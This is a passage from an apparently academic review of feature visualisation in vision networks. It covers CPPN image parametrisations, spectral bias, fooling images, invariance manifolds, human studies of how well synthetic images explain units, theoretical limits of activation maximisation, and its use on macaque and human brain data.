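Suppose a weight affects each pixel in a row of 224 in proportion to its horizontal position, negatively on the left and positively on the right. If the unit's pixel gradient is pure speckle, alternating between −1 and +1, neighbouring contributions to the weight's gradient nearly cancel, and the sum is 1.7. If the pixel gradient is instead −1 on the left half and +1 on the right, the sum is 195, 112 times as large. In both cases the step adds a smooth ramp to the image, since this weight cannot produce anything else. Adam rescales the sum, but when coarse and fine gradients of similar strength occur together, the coarse one determines which way the weight moves. The speckle that dominates an unregularised pixel search therefore has little influence here.

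A CPPN can still produce fine detail if it composes several layers. Suppose each layer holds a single number, with h₁ = |x|, where x is the position along a row of pixels, and each later layer computes h_k = |2h_{k−1} − 1|. Each later layer doubles the number of stripes because the absolute value folds its input in half. For x between −1 and 1, four layers give 8 light-and-dark cycles and eight layers give 128, more than the 112 that a row of 224 pixels can show. This fits the observation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* that deeper CPPNs give finer detail.

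These fine stripes depend on precise weights. If the first layer's weight falls by 1/128, or 0.8%, the pixel at x = 1 goes from white (1) to black (0) in the eight-layer network. In the four-layer network, the same change only darkens it to 0.94.

The same pattern holds in trained networks. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a deep ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. When they randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, its fit to the fast waves worsened much more than its fit to the slow ones. They call this preference for low frequencies *spectral bias*. One reason they give is that rapid variation requires large weights, and weights grow only gradually during training.

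A related explanation uses the matrix JJᵀ, which determines how fast each change to the image can happen. For a CPPN on a grid of pixels, JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits into separate directions, each with a speed set by one of the kernel's eigenvalues. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, very wide networks learn smoother patterns more easily. The 2018 CPPN is narrow and its inputs lie on a flat square, so the theorem describes it only loosely.

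Both studies train a network to match a target. As the network fits the target's slow waves, more of the remaining error is in the fast ones. Activation maximisation has no target, and strengthening broad shapes may keep raising the unit's activation for as long as the search runs. The evidence that broad shapes also come first here is an observation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* that only the major patterns are visible early in the run and fine details emerge later. An image from step 512 may therefore lack detail that would raise the unit's activation, simply because the search stopped.

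### Rendering at any size

The weights of a CPPN are not tied to a particular grid of pixels, so the same weights can produce a larger image when the network is given more closely spaced positions. The 2018 code, for example, trains the weights at 224 by 224 pixels and then renders the image at 800 by 800. Networks of this kind, now usually called *implicit neural representations*, are also useful for data that have no grid at all. *Implicit neural representations as a coordinate-based framework for continuous environmental field reconstruction* (2026) uses them to reconstruct a continuous map from scattered observations of plants and animals.

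A larger rendering gives no further information about the unit. Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, compare it to vector graphics. The edges stay clean at any magnification, but no new detail appears. The network under study never received the larger version during the search, so that version may not activate the unit as strongly.

### Restoring fine detail

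In 2020, Tancik and colleagues proposed a way round spectral bias, which is to feed the network sines and cosines of the position:

μ(x) = [sin(2πBx), cos(2πBx)]

Here x is the position and B is a matrix of frequencies drawn from a normal distribution. In the 2018 code, the horizontal coordinates of neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.016, so the layers must greatly amplify this difference to give the two pixels different colours. A sine input with 50 cycles across the picture can differ by up to 1.29 between the same two pixels, so a single weight can produce fine stripes.

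Dean and Cheney added 64 such inputs in their copying experiment. The extra inputs raised the similarity score from 0.62 to 0.71 with gradient descent, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.43 without it. They conclude that richer inputs help only if the search can use them.

Sine activation functions have a similar effect. *Direct Topology Tracking in Continuous Implicit Models* (2026) uses a network of this kind to represent scientific data with fine structure. Networks with Fourier inputs or sine activations still impose a smoothness prior, according to the review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024). This prior is strong enough that *Zero-shot Blind Image Denoising via Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) uses it to remove noise from a single image without any other data.

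In activation maximisation, Fourier inputs replace one assumption with another, because the spread of frequencies the researcher chooses for B favours patterns of a certain size, regardless of which size most activates the unit.

Tesfaldet and colleagues change the output instead of the input. Their Fourier-CPPN returns a set of 10 by 10 Fourier coefficients F for each colour at each position, and the colour value is the real part of

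I(x, y) = (1/10) Σ_m Σ_n F_mn(x, y) · e^{2πi(mx + ny)/10},

where m and n run from 0 to 9 and the position is in pixels. If the coefficients are the same throughout a region, the region fills with a texture that repeats every 10 pixels. If they change gradually, one texture blends into another. The network can therefore keep its preference for slowly varying outputs and still draw fur or pebbles. An ordinary CPPN is the special case with a single coefficient, which gives only a flat colour where its output is constant.

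Tesfaldet and colleagues used both kinds of network to reconstruct photographs of textures. The Fourier-CPPN's average error was a third lower than that of the 2018 CPPN, which smeared tiger fur and failed to draw part of a honeycomb. However, the Fourier-CPPN produces an obvious 10-pixel tiling in regions where its coefficients are constant.

Tesfaldet and colleagues then optimised both networks for a less specific task, matching a texture's Gram matrices (the measure of style described earlier). Both did worse than in the reconstructions, though the Fourier-CPPN's images were consistently better than the other network's. They suspect that the searches got stuck in local optima. That seems right, at least for the Fourier-CPPN. It had reconstructed similar photographs in detail, so it could probably have produced good solutions that the search did not find.

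This matters for interpreting units because a CPPN image may lack a detail if the unit doesn't respond to it, if the CPPN can't produce it, or if the optimisation didn't find weights that would. Tesfaldet and colleagues did not try activation maximisation, so their results don't show how often each happens in activation maximisation.

### What comes from the drawing network

Images from the 2018 design tend to have smooth contours and large areas of flat or gradually changing colour. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* compares them to paintings made with beams of light. The article presents them mainly for their style and does not compare their activations with those of pixel images.

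The activation functions can explain the flat areas without reference to the unit. An arctangent changes quickly near zero and levels off for large inputs, as does the sigmoid that produces the colours. If the weights are large, the output is nearly constant on either side of a narrow band, so the picture has two flat areas with a clean contour between them.

Symmetry can also come from these functions. The squared arctangent has the same value for s and −s, so its first-layer outputs are mirrored across the line where s = 0. Anything that later layers compute from these outputs alone appears on both sides of the line. The plain arctangent gives different values on the two sides, so the symmetry in the 2018 design is only partial. The code also offers the absolute value as an activation function, which makes the symmetry exact at the start. The first layer's biases are initially zero, so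 its outputs are identical at (x, y) and (−x, −y), and every pattern in the later layers looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees. This symmetry can disappear only as the ascent changes those biases.

One way to check whether a feature of the image comes from the unit or the CPPN is to keep the unit, the objective and the number of steps fixed while varying the CPPN's depth, width and activation function, with several seeds for each design. The 2018 code does part of this by rendering one GoogLeNet channel with four activation functions. An eye that appears in every version probably comes from the unit, while swirls that appear only with the arctangent are more likely to come from the CPPN. It is also useful to keep the CPPN design fixed and vary the unit, because anything that appears for many unrelated units is part of that design's style.

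Widening the network from 24 to 48 channels also raises the number of weights from 8,451 to 33,027, and the wider network may need a different learning rate. Comparing images at the same activation, as well as after the same number of steps, would help separate the effect of the design from the effect of search speed.

A more specific test can show whether the CPPN causes an image's symmetry. All the folds in the first layer initially pass through the point (0, 0), the centre of the picture. If the coordinates are shifted so that (0, 0) lies near a corner and the axis of symmetry moves there too, the CPPN is responsible. A face seen from the front, by contrast, should stay symmetrical about its own midline wherever it appears.

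### Regular images that people cannot recognise

An image can be free of speckle without showing anything meaningful. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images for image classifiers, they got *fooling images*, which people cannot recognise but which a network classifies with high confidence. They had hoped for meaningful images because visitors to Picbreeder had already used CPPNs to make pictures that both people and classifiers recognised.

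Their main experiments used an AlexNet classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, an evolutionary algorithm kept the image with the highest confidence so far and replaced it whenever a mutated image scored higher. One version of the algorithm mutated the pixel values of a 256 by 256 image, and the other mutated the structure, weights and activation functions of a CPPN. In a separate test, they ran gradient ascent on the pixels.

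| Search | What it changes | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pixel values | 20,000 generations | Median 21.59% |
| Evolution | CPPN | 5,000 generations | Median 88.11% |
| Gradient ascent | Pixel values | Until the target confidence | 99.99% |

Nguyen and colleagues did not run gradient ascent on CPPN weights, so their experiments do not directly test the 2018 method. Pixels can reach high confidence, since gradient ascent on them reached 99.99%. The median for evolved pixels was low because random mutation is a slow way to coordinate 196,608 separate numbers. A CPPN suits evolution much better because a mutation can change the whole picture in an orderly way.

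The experiments show that regular structure is not enough to make an image recognisable. The Picbreeder images prove that CPPNs can draw recognisable things, so the limits of CPPNs can't be the explanation. The search found such images when people chose which ones to keep, but usually didn't when selection was based on the classifier's confidence.

The images still show some features of their classes. The "baseball" image has red stitching on white, the "starfish" image has orange on blue, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not all of its typical features. This is partly because they maximised the probability rather than the score. They suggest that the dog and cat images got low confidence partly because ImageNet contains so many similar breeds, which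 makes it hard to raise one breed's score without also raising the scores of similar breeds.

Many of the images repeat one element several times. To find out whether the CPPN or the classifier was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies. In many images the classifier's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it. The small drop suggests that much of the remaining repetition comes from the CPPN's own tendency to repeat patterns.

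Another experiment shows how strong a CPPN's own style is. Nguyen and colleagues added a class of 9,000 fooling images to the training set and trained a new classifier. When they evolved CPPN images against it, the median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The new classifier also assigned 45 of 70 Picbreeder images to the fooling class, although its training set contained no pictures like them and people had chosen them for being recognisable. It had evidently learned something common to CPPN images, whatever they depict. Retraining did not protect a classifier of handwritten digits, which new images still fooled after 15 rounds.

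Some features of the fooling images are specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initial weights. When they tested images evolved for one network on the other, both networks gave the same top class for 64% of the images, but both had at least 99% confidence for only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same top class for only about a fifth of the images. Testing an image on a second network therefore helps to distinguish widely useful cues from quirks of the network under study, which are still real properties of that network.

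### Drawing a whole family of images

A CPPN can produce a different image for each value of an extra input z. *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, 2022) used this to map the full set of images that excite a neuron equally well. Optimising from repeated random starts, or optimising a batch of images kept a minimum distance apart, finds only separate points in that set.

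Their CPPN has eight hidden layers of 15 neurons and takes Fourier features of the position together with z. The search adjusts its weights to maximise the average, over many values of z, of

a(x_z)/a_max + c · log(S_near/S_far),

where x_z is the image for z, a_max is the activation of the best image from an ordinary pixel search, and c sets the weight of the second term. S_near and S_far are the averages of exp(similarity/τ) between x_z and the images for nearby and distant values of z. The second term makes the image change gradually with z while keeping distant values different. The method gives every image the same average brightness and contrast before measuring its activation.

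Baroni and colleagues first tested the method on artificial neurons whose best images were already known. One was the phase-invariant unit described earlier, for which these images form a ring as the stripes slide sideways. With z as an angle, the CPPN recovered the ring almost perfectly. It covered only half the ring when z ran along a line, because the two ends of the line counted as distant and the second term kept their images different. For a unit that prefers only one pattern, the CPPN learned to ignore z.

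The variations that appear in the family can depend on the setting τ. For a unit that tolerates changes in both the position and orientation of the stripes, a CPPN with two extra inputs captured both tolerances at τ = 0.3 but only the tolerance to position at τ = 10. A unit may therefore tolerate a variation that is missing from the family.

They then applied the method to a network trained to predict the responses of 458 neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques. For several neurons classified as complex cells using a separate measure, the CPPN produced stripes that slid sideways as z changed, with little change in the predicted response. This confirms a property that physiologists had known since the 1960s, and shows that the method can find it without anyone specifying it in advance.

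In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) use the CPPN's coordinates to compare neurons. They learn the family of images that excite one neuron, freeze the weights, and then search for the shift, rotation, scaling and shear of the coordinates that make the same family excite a second neuron as strongly as possible. Transforming a pixel image in these ways would require resampling it, whereas a CPPN computes the colours at the new positions.

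The comparison can give different results in each direction. For example, the single striped pattern that a phase-sensitive cell prefers also excites a phase-invariant cell, but most of the patterns that the phase-invariant cell prefers leave the phase-sensitive cell less active.

Bashiri and colleagues found five groups among the 100 macaque neurons that their model predicted best. Two large groups matched the classic simple and complex cells, and three smaller ones preferred more complicated patterns, such as a checkerboard texture. They chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, and they acknowledge that only new recordings from living neurons could confirm the three smaller groups. To check the model, they showed the images to a second network with a different architecture, trained on the same neurons. On average, the images produced 89% of the response that the second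 network gave to images optimised for it directly, so most of what they contain is not specific to the first network.

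## Tests of what the images reveal

The parametrisations restrict the search differently, so their images support different conclusions. The table compares pixel ascent on a 224 by 224 colour image, the fc6 generator used in DGN-AM, and the 2018 CPPN. Pixel ascent here includes ascent on spatial frequencies, because they can describe the same images.

| | Pixels | Generator network | CPPN |
|---|---|---|---|
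| Numbers the search adjusts | 150,528 | 4,096 | 8,451 |
| Reachable images | All | Those the generator can draw, mostly photograph-like | Those the small network can draw, mostly smooth |
| Usual start | Random noise | A random code | Uniform grey, with random hidden weights |
| Typical artefacts | Speckle, and one part repeated across the frame | Realistic details that the unit ignores | Flat areas, clean contours and symmetry |
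| What the image can show | A pattern that raises the activation, whether or not people recognise it | Objects and scenes that excite the unit, among those the generator can draw | Broad shapes and colours that excite the unit |
| What it cannot show | Whether the pattern occurs in photographs | Whether the unit needs every detail in the picture | Whether the unit also responds to fine texture |

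The entries come from separate studies that used different networks, units and settings. They describe tendencies and don't establish which parametrisation gives the most informative image of a particular unit. A controlled comparison would maximise the same units of one network with all three parametrisations, record the activations, and test how well people could then predict the units' responses to new images. The three main experiments with people, described next, tested only images from the pixel column.

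### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If an image explains a unit, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly, nine that activate it least, and two new photographs. One photograph came from the hundred or so, out of 50,000, that activate the channel most, and the other came from those that activate it least. Participants had to say which was which, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

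The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with the 2017 recipe. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster.

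The synthetic images therefore contain useful information about a unit, but participants made more than twice as many errors with them as with photographs. The gap was larger in a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other channels. With the same arrangement of reference images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of many papers do, accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than people without experience of such networks.

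Channels that looked easy to interpret did slightly better than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This is only mild reassurance about the hand-picked examples in publications, because just nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked.

Photographs may have helped participants more because the images they were judging were also photographs. Someone can match one beach scene to another without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs. That justifies testing on photographs, but the result doesn't show which type of reference better identifies the relevant part of a photograph.

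*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a related shortcut that uses the least activating references. In its example, these images show that the unit is not a corn detector, and participants can answer correctly by grouping the pictures by subject, though it is still hard to say what the unit does detect. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating references with images that contain almost no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, participants would then score 50%.

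This shortcut probably helps more when the references are photographs, because the two images to be judged are photographs too. But it cannot explain the whole advantage, since in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment photographs still did better when participants saw no weakly activating images.

The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so participants had to infer a channel's normal behaviour from its response far outside the normal range. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the ascent once the activation matched that of photographs, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

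### Predicting the effect of a change

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images separate what causes a channel to activate from what merely correlates with those causes. If so, people who have seen the images should be better at predicting how the channel's activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction on 18 channels of GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

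Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel, each with a square patch covering 16% of the picture. The patch was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the channel more.

Five groups of 50 crowdworkers each saw different references:

- No references: 60% correct.
- Nine synthetic images from the 2017 recipe: 67%.
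- Nine photographs, nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, or a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images: 66% to 67% in each group.

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored just one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

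Simple rules that don't depend on the channel did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the patch hides less of the main object scored 63%, as did choosing the copy in which it covers the less varied area. The first rule's score is an average over three of the researchers' judgements. Their majority vote would have scored 70%, more than the participants who saw synthetic images, though a vote of three people has an advantage over one person's answer.

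The experiment gives no evidence that synthetic images are better than photographs at showing what causes activations, but it is too coarse to rule this out for small features. A patch 40% as wide as the picture may cover an eye and much of the face around it, so the task could not distinguish an eye detector from a face detector. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations for the two patch positions differed more.

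Photographs lost their advantage in this task, where both choices show the same scene and matching by subject cannot help. The result supports the suspicion that such matching accounted for part of the photographs' lead in the earlier experiments.

Researchers have since used the occlusion task to evaluate newer methods that search in pixel or frequency space. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used it to test MACO on output-layer units of three networks, and Görgün and colleagues included it in their user study of VITAL.

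### Nine networks and harder choices

The first two studies covered only GoogLeNet, the network for which the 2017 recipe was developed. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on nine networks, asking participants to choose between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

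With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for all the networks. Synthetic images, made by gradient ascent on the image itself, helped less for every network. Participants did substantially better with synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50. This is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues obtaining clearer images from adversarially trained networks. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

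People also tended to do worse with synthetic images on networks that classify photographs more accurately, but this trend did not appear when the references were photographs. The units of newer networks may therefore be no harder to understand, and the recipe for synthesising images may work less well on them. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term to each network, but they could not revisit every setting designed for GoogLeNet.

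The most damaging result comes from a slightly harder version of the task, run on two networks. In this version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. In a collection of a million photographs, such an image still activates the unit more strongly than about 990,000 others do. Accuracy fell almost to 50% with synthetic references and also fell sharply with photographs as references. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in this one.

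The harder task would be unfair if the slightly weaker photographs activated the unit for a different reason from the strongest ones. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations over the whole dataset. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that both sets of photographs probably reflect the same type of behaviour. The check is inconclusive because two facets can produce overlapping ranges of activation. A shift like that of the tennis-ball feature described earlier could therefore occur without producing a second peak.

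In either case, seeing only the maximising image does little to help a reader predict how the unit will respond to most of the photographs that activate it.

These results do not carry over to generator or CPPN images. People may find the coherent objects in generator images easier to match to photographs, but the details the generator adds could also mislead them. The people who compared MACO with the diffusion method EnergyDPS did not predict any activations. The networks with altered classes are still the most direct test of whether a generator image reflects what the unit responds to. The evidence for CPPNs is mixed. Baroni and colleagues recovered the known preferences of artificial neurons, but networks classified the fooling images with high confidence even though the images were unrecognisable.

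### How the network processes a synthetic image

Researchers can also check whether a synthetic image of a class activates the same parts of the network as photographs of that class, instead of asking people to predict activations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Don't trust your eyes* for ten randomly chosen classes in GoogLeNet, with ten images per class made by the 2017 method.

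One test compares how the network processes pairs of images by calculating the rank correlation between their activations at each layer. This correlation is high when the same neurons are among the most active for both images. The results are rescaled so that 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes and 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class. A synthetic image that the network processes like a photograph of its class would score close to 1.

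In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, meaning that the synthetic image of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of other classes do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may activate the early layers somewhat differently from photographs, since it need not share their colours and fine textures. But they argue that an image meant to explain how the network recognises a cat should at least produce activations similar to those of cat photographs in the layers that detect parts of objects. They conclude that the method does not explain how networks process natural images.

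The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the correlation compares neurons at each position separately and so also falls when the same feature appears somewhere else. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. If one image activates the first channel on the left and another activates it on the right, their activations are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with a correlation of −1/3, although both images contain the same feature. The rescaling corrects for some of this, since photographs of one class also differ in layout. But the layout of a synthetic image full of repeated parts may differ from that of photographs more than photographs differ from one another. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

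The test also covers only one network, one recipe and class outputs. Running it on generator images would be useful, because their realistic textures might bring the early layers closer to their response to photographs. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, a high score would not prove that an image is faithful. If VITAL scored well, for example, that would be partly because its objective is to match photographs' activations.

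### What a maximum says about the rest of the function

Even a search that always finds the image with the highest activation does not show how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a set of proofs. They treat a unit as a function f that maps each image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations, f_max and f_min. The task is to predict f(x) for any other image x.

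The trivial strategy of predicting the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The first theorem implies that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network, is piecewise linear, or is monotonic. For any prediction strategy and any unit f, another unit f′ of the same type has the same two images and the same two activations, but the strategy's prediction for f′ is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

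For example, suppose an image is a single brightness x, and compare the units x¹⁰ and x^0.1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first has an activation of 0.001 and the second 0.93. A perfect visualisation would be identical for the two units, although one responds only to very bright images and the other to almost anything that is not black. The second theorem also shows that knowing the two extremes does not guarantee a correct answer even to the weaker question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

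Even knowing that a unit is linear (up to a constant) is not always enough. Consider two units with two pixels:

f₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

f₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both linear units reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1. They share the same extremes because, under a box constraint, the best image reveals only the signs of the weights. If the image's norm is fixed instead, the two extreme images and their activations determine a linear unit completely. The negative result for linear units therefore depends on the constraint placed on the image.

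A known limit on how fast the activation can change also helps if it is small. Suppose activations range from 0 to 1 and change by at most L per unit of distance between images. Every image within 1/(2L) of the maximum then has an activation of at least ½. In ordinary classifiers, changes too small to see can alter an activation greatly, so L is large and the guarantee covers only images very close to the maximum. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes, which may partly explain why people could make better use of the robust ResNet-50's synthetic images.

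The proofs are compatible with the 82% accuracy in the first human experiment because they concern the worst case. They show that some unit exists for which a given prediction fails, but training on photographs may seldom produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often they occur, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The human task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because participants only had to tell apart two photographs from opposite extremes.

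The theorem also assumes the user has less information than researchers normally do. Researchers can record the activation at every step of gradient ascent, which would immediately distinguish x¹⁰ from x^0.1. They can learn more from repeated runs and from photographs that produce moderate activations. The proofs are therefore a reason not to interpret a unit from its maximum alone, and many published images show only the maximum.

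If simple functions are easier to predict from their maximum, people should do better on units that are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet for which human scores were available. They started gradient ascent from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between steps, which would be zero for a linear unit. Units with smaller angles tended to have higher human scores (rank correlation −0.36), most clearly in the first few steps. They call this preliminary evidence, and the correlation leaves most of the variation between units unexplained.

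### Images as hypotheses

Defenders of the method can accept most of these results because they do not treat an image as proof. *Feature Visualization* concedes that the technique will never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. It uses synthetic images to suggest what a unit detects, then checks the suggestion against dataset examples, as with the unit that turned out to respond to fur. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods.

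The two sides therefore disagree more about how good the hypotheses are than about practice. In the occlusion experiment, participants who saw photographs and synthetic images together did no better than those who saw only one kind, which is evidence against a quick benefit from combining them. But the crowdworkers took only about four to nine seconds per trial and could not test their ideas on further images. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects fur can collect photographs with and without fur and measure the activations.

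The reliability of such a check depends on the photographs chosen for it. Those with the highest activations can all contain the same misleading details alongside the relevant feature, and a small change in the threshold can change many of the photographs selected, as Zhou and colleagues warn. A better check would include photographs with low and moderate activations, and edited copies in which only the suspected feature changes.

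Synthesis also has uses for which photographs are a poor substitute. *Feature Visualization* mentions exploring how an image would have to change to also activate a second neuron, and tracking how a feature develops as the network trains. The experiments with people did not test these uses. However, a network's makers can design it to produce misleading visualisations, which is a risk when the network comes from an untrusted source.

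### Tests on brains

Neuroscientists can measure how a living neuron responds to an image, but they cannot backpropagate through the neuron. To find images that activate it strongly, they can search without a gradient, or they can build a model that predicts the neuron's response and run gradient ascent on the model. They can then check whether either method worked by showing the final images to the animal or person and measuring the neuron's response.

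Ponce and colleagues (2019) evolved images for visual neurons, using a deep generative network to generate the candidates. This avoids errors from modelling the neuron, but methods of this kind need many repeated measurements. As in DGN-AM, the generator also limits which images the search can find and may supply some of the detail in the final image.

Bashivan and colleagues (2019) modelled neurons in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area, using the activations of a single layer of a trained image network. They then ran activation maximisation on the model, and the resulting images activated the real neurons.

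Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the same approach to people, whose brain activity they measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each of which contains a very large number of neurons. The method works as follows:

1. Feed the frames of film clips that people watched in a scanner to Inception V3, a trained classifier.
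2. Reduce the activations of each layer to roughly 5,000 numbers, which gives about 78,000 per frame.
3. Fit a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the response of each voxel.
4. Starting from noise, run 2,500 steps of ascent on the predicted response of one voxel or a whole region, adjusting spatial frequencies and applying random transformations.
5. Show the images made for whole regions to people in the scanner.

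The images for single voxels matched what is known about the visual system. One voxel was in left V2, an early visual area, in a part that handles the lower right of the visual field. Its image had high-contrast patches at the lower right. Images for voxels in face areas showed eyes and mouths.

For the test in the scanner, Shinkle and Lescroart synthesised images for five regions, including ones that prefer faces, bodies and scenes. In each participant, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for any other region. Chance alone would produce this result in about one region of five. The difference in activation was statistically significant in three regions for the first participant but only in the face area for the second. The significance threshold was not corrected for testing several regions, so the weaker results need caution.

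In another test, four people viewed images synthesised from the average predictions for four others. In the early visual area V3, the body area and the face area, images made for the region activated it significantly more than images made for other regions. This suggests that the images capture preferences people share and do not depend only on errors in one person's model.

The study adds evidence that Bladon and Bent's predictions could not provide, because a pattern that merely exploited a quirk of the artificial network would be unlikely to activate the matching part of a real brain. As in Bladon and Bent's study, the facial features could not have come from an image generator. The model still introduces a prior, however, because its features come from a network trained to classify photographs, and ascent can find only the preferences that those features can express.

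The comparisons between regions show that the images are selective, but not whether a synthetic image activates a region more strongly than the best photograph does, or which details of the image cause the response. Shinkle and Lescroart acknowledge that they described the content of the images only by eye.

They also criticise methods based on GANs and diffusion models for working with only a few model architectures and training objectives. This objection seems too strong, since a separate generator can be connected to any differentiable model of the brain, just as DGN-AM connects one to classifiers.

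The voxel images also suggested two findings outside the standard regions. One group of voxels in the posterior parietal lobe produced scene-like images and matched the position of a scene-selective area that Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2024. Another group, just behind a known scene area, produced images resembling upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart present the second finding as a hypothesis that needs its own experiment.
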